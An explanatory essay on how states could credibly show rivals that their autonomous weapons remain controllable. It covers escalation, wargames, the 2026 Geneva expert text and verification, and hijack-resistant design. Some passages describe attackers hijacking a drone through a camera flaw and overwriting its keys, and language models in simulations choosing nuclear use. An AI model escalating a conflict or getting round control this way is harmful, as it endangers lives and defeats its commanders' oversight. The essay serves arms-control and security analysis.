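# How states could credibly assure rivals that their autonomous military systems remain under control

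## What a rival fears and why a promise does not settle it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can identify, select and engage targets without a human operator stepping in, a definition close to the wording states are discussing in Geneva. Armed forces want such weapons because they react faster than people and keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to their operators. Other states have reason to worry about both features, since they cannot see what limits the owner has set or whether those limits hold. The owner may therefore want to assure rivals that the weapons are controllable, meaning that they act only within the limits their commanders set, that a commander can stop them in time or they disable themselves, and that they accept orders only from those commanders.

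Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that if fully autonomous lethal systems are already appearing in combat, even in limited form, leaders will have much less room for judgment or deliberate de-escalation in a crisis.

Suppose that one state's armed uncrewed boat (uncrewed meaning only that nobody is aboard) opens fire at night on another state's patrol vessel in a disputed strait and kills two sailors. Within the hour the owner's foreign ministry phones to say that it gave no such order. The officers advising the rival government have a radar track, some recorded radio traffic and a few shell fragments. From these they cannot tell whether:

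- a commander ordered the shot;
- a sensor or a piece of software failed;
- a third party had taken over the boat, or had fed it false navigation signals;
- the boat did exactly what its programmers intended, under rules that nobody had thought through for this situation.

The fragments look the same in all four cases. Brookings' *Steps Toward AI Governance* makes the general point that other states see both technical failures and deliberate uses as actions by a military platform, and that the injured government may well retaliate. The official on the phone may not know what happened either.

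Assurances about control do not help if a commander ordered the shot. Otherwise, the state offering them has three fears to answer: that the system will act outside its orders, that somebody will hijack it, and that it will escalate by starting or widening a fight nobody chose. Good engineering can greatly reduce the risks of disobedience and hijacking. Escalation is harder to prevent, because a boat can be fully controllable and still carry orders that make war more likely. The rival also cannot fully rule out a deliberate attack. A government that ordered the shot has good reason to call it a malfunction, so a rival that accepts such explanations too readily encourages more of them.

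### How a working weapon can start a fight

Strategists distinguish two ways a conflict can escalate without anyone wanting it to. Accidental escalation starts with an accident or an unplanned act, as when the boat's software mistakes a signal flare for a missile launch. Inadvertent escalation starts with a planned act that the other side interprets in a way the planner did not foresee. Burgess Laird gives an example of the second in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary published by RAND, an American research institute. NATO, trying to expel a Russian invasion force from the Baltics, sends autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. NATO considers this an ordinary part of a conventional campaign. But Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so even though the swarms work as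 intended, Moscow could see the start of an attack on its deterrent and feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while it still can.

Speed is the most familiar reason why a working system can escalate a conflict. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that routine military mistakes could become catastrophic before people have time to intervene. The usual comparison is with the "flash crash" of 2010, described in Keating's *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), when trading programs reacting to one another took nearly 9 percent off the Dow Jones within minutes. The index recovered in less than an hour, but the sinking of a patrol vessel could not be undone. Laird argues that speed also gives a state a motive to strike first if it expects to lose at machine speed.

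Rigid rules are a separate problem. A human captain can work with an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" (an example from CNAS). For a conventionally programmed boat, someone has to translate that instruction in advance into specific conditions, such as distance, closing speed and whether a weapon is uncovered. Commanders cannot foresee every encounter in a contested strait, and in a crisis they may have committed themselves to actions they would no longer choose.

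Current language models easily interpret broad guidance, which CNAS said in 2021 even the most advanced AI could not understand at all. It is unclear whether they would apply it sensibly once missiles were in the air. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that no method exists for verifying that an advanced model in a military role will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

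Autonomous systems may also misread context. Governments often signal restraint by easing off to give the other side a chance to talk. Laird points out that software built to exploit every tactical opportunity might classify that pause as an opening and press the attack, or classify a show of resolve as preparation for an imminent strike.

Human crews also misjudge confrontations. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59, under depth-charge attack and unable to reach Moscow, nearly fired a nuclear torpedo. Uncrewed boats may calm some crises, since a government that loses one has no dead crew to avenge. Autonomy therefore may not make every confrontation worse, but a rival can reasonably fear the boats even if it fully believes they are free of faults.

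### What wargames have found

Much of the public evidence on how officials would react comes from wargames, in which people play decision-makers in an invented crisis. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) drew on one with AI and autonomous forces. In that game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment, so they were bargaining with the setting that a rival most wants left alone. The report is exploratory by its own description. Laird co-wrote it, so it and the commentary are not independent sources.

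*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), a larger and better controlled study from Stanford University, put 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds into 48 teams, mainly to compare them with language models playing the same game. The players' briefing, the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), describes an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait with Chinese militia boats manoeuvring dangerously close. The group has a new AI system that networks all its ships' defences. The system has passed its tests but has never operated in a crisis. It can leave the final decision to fire with a human or run fully autonomously, and full autonomy makes it 25 to 30 percent more effective in combat.

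Each team advised the president on whether and how to use the system. The researchers varied at random whether they told the team that the weapon's accuracy was high or low, and that its crew was well or badly trained. In the second move, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The teams then planned a response to China. The researchers also randomized whether China sought to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

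China's posture had a detectable effect on what the teams chose, but accuracy and training did not. The experiment had only about a dozen teams for each combination of accuracy and training, so it could have missed a moderate effect, and the players leaned towards an American perspective. Still, the result suggests that once a machine has hurt people, the injured side's reaction matters more than the machine's specifications. An assurance is meant to influence that reaction, but the experiment could not show whether a good explanation would have calmed Beijing, because Beijing's reaction was scripted.

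Keating, a journalist, played a later version in the autumn of 2025, this time from the Chinese side, with a bipartisan group of staffers and China specialists in Washington. Their system had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests. Every group kept it in the mode that required a human to give the final order, even as the crisis worsened. It still malfunctioned, fired on an American vessel and killed Americans. The designers had written a misfire into the game, so the result doesn't measure how often human approval fails. But it does show a problem with the most common promise in this field, that a human approves every shot, because a misfire by a state that has made this promise looks like an attack someone ordered.

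Some evidence, however, counts against the idea that the mere presence of AI leads experienced officials to escalate. For *Algorithmic Stability*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, ran two games in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. Two invented nuclear powers faced off over a small ally, and players were randomly assigned to know or not know how far the rival had built AI into its forces. In the opening round, where each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, the groups' choices did not differ significantly. Players who lacked the information did reach out more through diplomats, and said that a shared understanding of both sides' AI would make things more stable. CSIS concludes that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms raise the likelihood of escalation, but only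 once fighting has begun. A sample of 29 people is too small to establish that ignorance is harmless in the early stages.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, complain that most wargames billed as analytic have too few runs and too few controls, and that games bias players towards action in a way that real life does not. Their own small test used language models as players. Kenneth Payne, in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), had found tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of such simulations. League and Dawson's models kept finding ways out of the dispute until the designers gave one side the explicit objective of resolving it on its own terms, after which the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson acknowledge that three cases with a few runs each settle nothing, and language models playing presidents are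 very different from software steering a boat. But if one line in the instructions can reverse the outcome, a wargame cannot establish how likely a real encounter is to escalate. It can show that a path to escalation exists and that experienced people will take it.

### Why saying so persuades little

When the boat's owner phones its rival to say "our boats never fire without an officer's approval," the assurance is what political scientists call cheap talk, a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. A costly signal is an act that is easier for a state with nothing to hide than for one that is bluffing. For example, an owner that trusts its boats can let the rival's officers choose when it demonstrates the stop command, while a bluffer that agreed to this would risk a very public failure.

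Even a true statement of peaceful purpose runs into the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. A government buys autonomous boats to guard its harbours, and its neighbour, seeing a fleet that could blockade its own harbours, buys boats too. CNAS adds that fear of falling behind pushes each side to cut testing short and field systems early. A rival who feels that pressure at home will discount the other side's claim to have tested thoroughly.

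Sincerity does not solve this, because a government can be honest and still wrong about how its boat will behave. According to the same report, autonomous systems can be so complex that the people using them do not know what they will do in some situations. Many costly signals, such as a leader staking a public reputation on a pledge, show only that the government means what it says. To show that it is also right about its software, the government has to let an observer watch the software in conditions where it could fail.

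A rival also has reason to doubt a promise of control because a state can gain from appearing to have *less* of it. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British members of parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia, and randomly varied the threat Moscow made to keep NATO from helping. They found that explicit nuclear threats were more credible than vague ones. In all three studies they also found some evidence, which they call somewhat inconsistent, that threats backed by an automated launch system were more credible or more effective than threats that left the decision with humans. Leaders who automate the launch make it harder to doubt that they will carry out the threat, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. These were survey answers about nuclear weapons, so applying them to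 armed boats is a guess. If the finding does carry over, a government that promises full control in peacetime may be tempted to hint at the opposite in a crisis, as the players in the RAND game did with their autonomy settings, and its rival will anticipate this.

### Confidence-building measures

Governments have traditionally used confidence-building measures in place of bare promises. These are steps, taken by one state or agreed among several, that are meant to reduce mistrust and prevent unintended conflict. There are four traditional kinds.

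- **Exchanging information.** States tell each other about forces, exercises or incidents. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban crisis, belongs here.
- **Observers and inspections.** A state lets others look for themselves, as under the Open Skies Treaty, whose members flew unarmed observation flights over one another's territory.
- **Rules of the road.** Forces that meet follow agreed conduct. The standard case is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 between the United States and the Soviet Union.
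- **Limits on forces.** States restrict where their forces go or what they do there, for instance by keeping armed boats a fixed distance from a disputed line.

Arms control restricts which weapons states may have, or how many, usually through a binding agreement with some form of verification, in which another party checks whether a state is keeping its commitment. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated such limits on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles. Confidence-building measures mostly leave the arsenal unchanged and instead address what a rival knows about it and how the forces behave when they meet. The distinction is less clear for limits on forces, since a rule that keeps armed boats out of a strait restricts their use but not their number.

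The United States, China and Russia are the main opponents of new legal limits on autonomous weapons, which Small Wars Journal attributes to a wish to stay flexible and keep a military advantage. They would give up less under a measure that let them keep the weapons. But an observer who learns enough to be reassured may also learn how to defeat the weapon, and a military will weigh that risk before it allows an inspection.

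## Stating what is promised: the Geneva text and claims a rival can check

Before a rival can check a state's promise of control, the state has to say what it is promising. "Our boats are under control" could mean that an officer approves every shot, that an officer approved the whole mission in advance, or only that someone ashore could have recalled the boat if the radio had worked. A government that means only the last of these can make the statement honestly, even though its rival takes it to mean that an officer approves every shot.

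States have spent more than ten years in Geneva looking for more exact words. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems drafts by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The group's 2026 text is the closest states have come to a shared vocabulary of control, and a government writing an assurance will probably borrow from it. But the diplomats' aim was to keep autonomous weapons within the law of war rather than to reassure rivals.

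### What the experts agreed

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report contains a non-binding "set of elements" that states could use in a later agreement, if they conclude one. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements the following week at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements are a definition of the weapons, a statement that the law of war applies to them, a requirement of control and human judgment with measures to implement it, steps to reduce risk over a weapon's lifetime, and provisions on responsibility.

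The definition, in paragraph 25, is the familiar one of a weapon that can pick and engage its own targets. An earlier version, in the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December, makes clear that a weapon counts even if an operator set the parameters of the target beforehand. Shortly before the adoption in September, In den Bosch put the group's understanding of the final version on record. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, so a weapon is covered because of what it can do, whatever its intended purpose or primary function, and the group had declined to adopt proposals based on either.

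On this reading, an owner could hardly exclude a boat from the definition by saying that it was built for patrol and seldom uses its targeting software. That helps a rival in principle, but the targeting capability lies in code, which radar and cameras cannot detect.

The definition excludes weapons that engage a specific target or group of targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked. In den Bosch's example was a particular formation that personnel had identified. If they name only a category and the system works out which objects belong to it, the definition still covers the weapon. The exclusion therefore applies to a boat sent to attack one vessel that an officer has picked out on a screen, but not to a boat told to engage any missile craft in the area. The crew of the patrol vessel would see the same thing in both attacks.

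During the drafting, some delegates wanted the exception to depend on the moment of engagement as well. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation objected that the essential question was who determines the target, and that a human who has done so has already made the critical judgment. That may be right for the law of war, but the moment matters a great deal to a rival worried about escalation, because a strike that made sense at noon could land at six in the evening, while the two foreign ministers are talking by phone.

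Paragraph 36, on control, comes closest to an assurance. Three days before the adoption, Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, listed the main components of the draft in its statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026):

- a responsible chain of command oversees the weapon, so that a human can assess whether its use is lawful;
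- commanders restrict the operation, for instance its scale, types of target, duration, area and number of engagements;
- only a human can change the target and mission parameters;
- someone can deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

The December draft is more specific on two of these. Its clause on mission parameters names real-time machine learning as one way a system might rewrite its own limits. Its clause on deactivation lets states choose whether to ensure that the weapon can be deactivated "in a timely manner", build in a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself, or do both.

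### What states cut and reworded at the end

Delegations were still changing the text on the last evening. Austria later complained that a few of them had brought many last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. Several of the changes affect what a rival could conclude from the text.

The largest cut was a paragraph in the December draft that called on states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. In den Bosch removed it on 3 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that some delegations would not accept "shall", which is treaty language, and that "should" risked weakening obligations states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the loss. Armenia had wanted the text to address the risk that such systems end up with someone other than the intended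 recipient. That risk also concerns rivals, because they can rely little on the original owner's assurance once someone else has the system.

Another change separated the word "human" from "control". The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the final report requires "control and human judgment". In an earlier session that week, Israel had said the old phrase could suggest that a human controls the system continuously, whereas in its view people can exercise judgment through the system's design, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it. Britain added that mechanisms operated by humans are only one part of the controls a state may need. Human Rights Watch had asked for "human" to stay attached to both nouns. With the new wording, a state can more easily say that it meets the requirement when nobody is watching the boat.

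In the same session, Singapore objected to a proposal that humans keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout the operation. It argued that in air defence, threats arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully. This is a fair objection for missiles, but it is weaker for a patrol boat that is idle for most of a night, when people would have more time to intervene.

The limits on targets also weakened. The December draft would have confined the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The draft of July 2026 had no such restriction on targets, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to restore a stricter form of it. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC proposed limiting the weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. These objects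 stay military, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon. In the last week, the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt also asked the chair to restore the reference to the number of engagements, which his latest suggestions had left out.

Some smaller edits had the opposite effect or made little difference. The chair replaced terms such as "substantially" with "material" in the clause on changes to mission parameters, because he found the older terms ambiguous. Between December and July the drafters had added a requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The chair kept it in the version of 3 September, with an explanation of what those terms mean in practice, even though some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms in the law of war. He also cut back the paragraphs on accountability so that they would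 not interfere in states' internal affairs.

A government that quotes the text in a pledge should take the wording from the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report beside two drafts of it, two versions of the rolling text and two sets of suggestions from the chair. A rival's lawyers will notice if the pledge follows one of those instead.

Human Rights Watch concluded in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. In *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states that had already said the elements could serve as a basis for negotiations.

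### The November conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, did not authorise treaty negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and that states will decide only after the drafting is done whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says the final session ran until shortly before five in the morning without overcoming Russian objections.

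Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. Both reactions are reasonable. States previously had a mandate only to formulate elements for an instrument, and they have now committed themselves to drafting one. But each state keeps its veto, and the CCW has produced no new law on any weapon in 30 years.

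The balance of opinion is easier to see in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. In November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the next resolution by 156 to 5, with the United States now among the opponents. Assembly resolutions on such matters are not binding, so the majority cannot oblige the states with the most advanced weapons to give assurances about them.

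### Where the main states stand

The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. It argues that existing law is enough, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported from the March talks. According to *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, US delegates have also resisted fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control". They have relied instead on eleven guiding principles from 2019, under which humans cannot hand their responsibility to machines. In September the American delegate praised the draft but said work remained to make sure that any sentence presented as law stated the law correctly and that any other sentence was clearly marked as not law.

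Russia also holds that the law of war already covers these weapons, and it told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional preventive restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. Russia accepts that human control is important for obeying the law, but it wants each state to decide on the forms and methods of that control. This last position causes a rival the most trouble, because a state that defines control for itself can keep its promise by changing the definition, and no outsider can show that the promise was broken.

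China's position is less clear. It welcomed the GGE's report, supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a next mandate that everyone could accept, but didn't say whether the result should be binding. In a 2022 working paper for the group, China had proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five characteristics, including that nobody can terminate the weapon once it has started and that it evolves through learning beyond what humans expect. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a ban this narrow would restrict China little. An armed boat with a working stop command would probably fall outside it.

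Türkiye joined the consensus but attached a long statement. It does not want the GGE's work to become the basis for a binding instrument. Because it is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, one of the main treaties on the conduct of war, it insisted that each "must" in the text refers only to duties a state already has. It does not accept that control means constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that nothing in the report requires states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. The chair asked whether anyone else wished to speak, and nobody did.

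The European states hold different positions. Austria, Belgium and Ireland are among the seven states leading the campaign for a treaty, and Austria argued in September that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Switzerland called the September text the minimum it could accept, and wanted to keep the draft's two-tier structure, which prohibits some systems and regulates the rest. France could accept the draft because it was a collection of elements and not yet a treaty, and Portugal was likewise willing to be flexible because nobody was making new law. Britain has emphasized preserving consensus and finding a next step with broad support.

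The other leaders of the treaty group are Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They and most other governments at the conference say the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Panama gave another reason during the GGE's last week, saying that without human control it may be impossible to establish who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would otherwise be a war crime. Bangladesh, which also wants negotiations, warned that phrases such as "can limit" could make essential safeguards optional. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support or are open to a binding instrument.

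### Why the text would not reassure a rival

Suppose the owner of the boat in the strait announces that it follows the GGE's elements exactly. Its rival would learn mainly that the owner has publicly accepted that a chain of command is accountable for the weapon, but most of the rival's fears would remain.

The main difficulty is that the text concerns conduct in war. An enemy patrol vessel is a lawful target in wartime, so a boat could follow every rule on distinguishing soldiers from civilians and still start a war by sinking one. The rival wants to know whether the boat will fire at all in peacetime. Late changes to the text widened this gap somewhat. Earlier drafts tied control to compliance with "international law, in particular" the law of war, and that wording could include the rules on when a state may use force. Bangladesh wanted to keep the broad wording for that reason. In den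 Bosch's summary of the adopted report mentions only the international law that applies in armed conflict.

Self-defence is another gap. In its statement, Türkiye interprets the clause on mission parameters as allowing autonomous functions, including self-protection, as long as a human authorised the parameters beforehand. Many navies would agree, since automatic guns already protect ships from missiles. But the boat's software might well have classed the shot that killed two sailors in the strait as self-protection. If an officer had approved the self-protection rule a month earlier, the boat's owner could call that human control, but it would not make the sailors' government any safer.

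The December draft does not cover hijacking, and a responsible chain of command does not help if someone outside it controls the boat. The draft does not mention hacking, stolen credentials or false navigation signals, although one of the 2019 guiding principles was that states should consider safeguards against hacking and spoofing (feeding a system false signals).

The December draft has no provision that lets one state verify what another has done. It encourages states to share how they legally review new weapons, but only voluntarily and subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It calls for internal investigations after incidents that may have broken the law of war. In den Bosch's outline of the adopted report contains no verification either, and Türkiye's statement on source code shows how at least one state would respond to a request for it. The omission is unsurprising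 because the CCW's negotiators come from a tradition in which each state trains its own soldiers and reviews its own weapons, and the text applies that tradition to software.

Even a state that wanted to check would have trouble telling compliance from a breach. The draft requires that deactivation be timely and that commanders can adequately anticipate effects, but it sets no time limit for deactivation. The ICRC, defending the measures against attempts to dilute them, pointed out that they contain no maximum area or duration. Canada regards them as neither existing nor cumulative obligations. The vague terms made it possible for 128 states to agree, but they also make the text unable to settle a dispute between two of those states.

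The GGE could add some of what is missing before 2028. But verification would need the consent of states that have just declined to commit to binding rules, so a state whose autonomous systems worry its neighbours has little reason to wait for it. Two governments, or one acting alone, can use the Geneva text's headings and add specific numbers.

### Turning "under control" into claims that can fail

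In 2024, Thomas Shugart, a former American submarine officer, listed what a rival can readily verify about uncrewed forces and what it cannot. The first list includes a vehicle's position, markings and broadcasts, and the second includes its degree of autonomy and the rules of engagement programmed into it.

The difference is whether the evidence depends on the owner's cooperation. A coastguard with radar, a camera and a radio receiver can find out where a boat is, what number is painted on its hull and whether it is transmitting its identity, all without the owner's permission, and it can check again the next day. How the boat decides to fire depends on software and settings inside the hull, and two boats that look identical may differ in a single line of configuration. An owner can provide evidence about these by staging demonstrations or letting inspectors examine the code, but the rival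 still has to ask whether the boat it was shown is the same as the boat at sea.

So a careful owner breaks the general promise into separate claims and words each one so that a specific observation would prove it false. Take the promise that "our boats never fire without an officer's approval". A rival would want to know:

- which boats it covers, and whether boats on loan to an ally count;
- whether an officer approves each shot, each target or each mission;
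- what the boat does if it loses contact after receiving approval;
- whether there are exceptions, for example for guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

A promise that overlooks exceptions can be false from the first day. This would happen if a navy whose ships carry automatic anti-missile guns promised that a human approves every engagement by every system. Its rival probably knows about the guns and will trust the rest of the declaration less. A narrower version might read: "No armed uncrewed boat fires on a crewed vessel unless an officer has selected that vessel within the past two minutes. If contact is lost for longer than that, the boat locks its weapon." Two minutes is only an illustration, and a real owner would choose a limit its boats can meet in bad weather. This version promises less, but a log showing that the officer selected the vessel an hour before the boat fired would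 disprove it.

The table applies this to six claims an owner might make about its boats. Shugart's distinction separates the top two claims from the other four.

| Claim | Evidence a rival could get | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Armed uncrewed boats stay at least a stated distance from the disputed line. | Its own radar, patrols and satellite pictures, compared with the positions the boats broadcast. | A boat switches off its broadcast or reports a false position on a night when nobody is watching. False navigation signals could also carry it across the line without the owner knowing. |
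| Every armed uncrewed boat carries a declared marking and broadcasts its identity. | Photographs and radio recordings, checked against a list from the owner. | The owner leaves some boats off the list, or someone else copies the markings. |
| An officer selects every crewed vessel that a boat fires on, and the software cannot change that rule. | Written orders, a demonstration, protected logs, or an inspection of the software. | The owner changes a setting after the inspection. Or the officer approves whatever the screen proposes, so that the approval is real but the judgment is not. |
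| A boat ceases fire within a stated number of seconds of an order, and locks its weapon after a stated time without contact. | Repeated trials, with the rival choosing the moment and the conditions. | The command works in the trial and fails when an enemy jams the radio, or the boats at sea run different software. |
| A boat accepts orders only from its own commanders. | A review of the design, and the results of attempts by independent specialists to take the boat over. | An attacker knows a weakness that the specialists missed, or has stolen valid codes. |
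| In peacetime a boat does not fire first. | Published rules of engagement, simulated encounters, and the boats' record in real ones. | Secret rules differ from the published ones, or a sensor mistakes a flare for a missile and the boat "returns" fire that nobody opened. |

The easiest claims to check reveal the least about control. A boat can stay on its own side of the line for a year, correctly marked and broadcasting, with software that would shoot at the first flare. The claim about not firing first matters most to a rival, but good evidence for it is the hardest to get, because a long record of quiet encounters does not show how the boat would behave in an unfamiliar one. An assurance built only from the two claims at the top would be easy to verify but would not establish whether the boat would fire first.

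Those two claims still have a considerable advantage after an incident. If a boat fires from inside the zone its owner promised to keep it out of, the owner has broken its word whatever the cause, and both governments can establish this from a radar track within the hour. If the boat was where it should have been, the rival still has to ask about orders and software. An owner can also choose the distance to limit the damage if the claims a rival cannot check turn out to be false, for instance by keeping the boats too far away for their weapons to reach the other side's usual patrols.

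Some claims also go out of date faster than others. The rival can check a boat's position every day, but a claim about software applies only to the version that somebody examined, and an update the next morning may make it untrue without anyone having lied. For the four lower claims, the owner should therefore name the software version and say how it will notify its rival of a change. It should also promise only what it can know. It can say that the boat stopped in all of the owner's trials and list the conditions, because witnesses can confirm this. It should not promise that the boat will always stop, because that is a prediction, and the first failure would also discredit the owner's other claims.

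## Building systems whose control can be shown

An owner that has promised specific behaviour needs boats that can keep that promise, and a rival will more easily believe it if only a few simple parts have to work. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, describes three types of control. An armed force can limit how it uses the weapon, such as by target, area and time; control the surroundings, such as by keeping civilians out; and have people supervise the weapon and intervene. In an international strait the owner controls very little of the surroundings, so its assurance depends mostly on the boat's design and on the people supervising it from shore.

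### Commands that only the owner can give

Signed commands are the basic protection against hijacking. The control station uses a secret key to compute a signature for each message, and an autonomous boat checks the signature with a matching public key and ignores any message that fails. The boat never holds the secret key, so an enemy that captures one boat cannot forge orders to the others. Each message also needs a serial number or timestamp so that the boat can reject a valid order that an enemy has recorded and replayed. Encrypting the messages also hides their contents.

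None of this addresses disobedience or escalation, because a signature only shows that an order is authentic. Signing can also fail to prevent hijacking if someone steals the secret key or gets into the boat's computer another way. *Air & Space Forces Magazine*'s "DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo" describes a demonstration of the second kind of failure on a small quadcopter. Without breaking the encryption, the attackers got in through a flaw in the quadcopter's video camera, overwrote the keys that protected its link to the ground station, and flew it back to their own base.

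### HACMS

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to close such routes with formal verification. Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as its specification requires. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by engineers who took part, says that in 2013 professional attackers hired by DARPA broke into the original software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized autonomous helicopter, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

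The engineers ran the software of the mission computer, which talks to the ground station, on seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines of code whose behaviour researchers had already proved. They did not try to prove every line of the remaining software correct. The kernel divided that software into sealed compartments that could exchange only specified messages. The camera software, which the engineers expected to have flaws, ran in a separate compartment from the code that handled the keys and passed orders to the flight computer. Kathleen Fisher, who started the programme, reports in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the researchers proved the vehicle was protected against malformed and unauthenticated messages and would act on any authenticated message it received.

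According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the attackers then had six weeks with the rebuilt helicopter and failed. DARPA next gave them full control of the camera's compartment, and they could not break out of it. They also had all the code and documentation. In February 2017 they attacked again while the helicopter was flying in Arizona, using malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick that someone had plugged in during maintenance. A safety pilot was on board (two test pilots, according to DARPA). The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight.

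This is good evidence that engineers can make hijacking much harder, because the attackers had more help than a real enemy would expect and had hacked the same helicopter before. But DARPA writes as if the whole program had the certainty of a theorem, while the engineers say that their tools did not yet provide an overall proof of the system's security, that they assumed the cryptography was sound, and that they left basic radio jamming out of scope.

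The camera also makes the result harder to apply to weapons. On the Little Bird, the worst an attacker in the camera's compartment could do was send false data to the mission software, which checked what it received. But an armed boat may use its camera to pick targets, so an attacker who controls the pictures could make the boat fire without leaving the compartment.

DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) reports that the US Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, for a project of about 24 months, so the work should run until mid-2027. The project begins with past versions of the Reaper's software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* page also describes plans for smaller projects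 in which a team attacks a system, engineers apply the verified tools, and a second assessment measures the difference. A rival would learn more from that comparison than from one successful defence.

The main obstacle to formal verification has been labour. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) lists scarce expertise, a steep learning curve and unpolished tools among the drawbacks. Language models are starting to reduce the work. *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turned plain-English requirements for an infant incubator into more than 40 formal specifications, with code that passed the proof checker. An earlier model without the team's added rules spent 33 minutes on the task and could not finish a single specification. An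 incubator is far simpler than a weapon, but proofs that take less work would still help with assurance, because an owner could renew its evidence each time it changed the software.

### Separate authority to arm

An owner can also separate the authority to fire from the authority to steer. The crew ashore steers the boat, but the weapon stays locked until an officer elsewhere releases it with a different key. The lock works best as a switch in the firing circuit, outside the main computer, where neither a software fault nor a hijacker who has taken over the steering can close it. The lock addresses the fears of disobedience and hijacking, and helps somewhat with escalation because a second person has to decide that the boat should be able to shoot. It stops helping once a government releases the weapons for a whole patrol or hands out the codes at the start of a crisis, because the rival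 then has to rely on the software again.

The precedent is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. According to Bellovin (2004), PALs are meant to stop enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and America's allies. The original concern was allied forces in Europe, with whom the United States had stationed nuclear weapons. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks fitted so that those forces could not use the weapons on their own. Designers build the locks deep into the weapon to make them hard to bypass.

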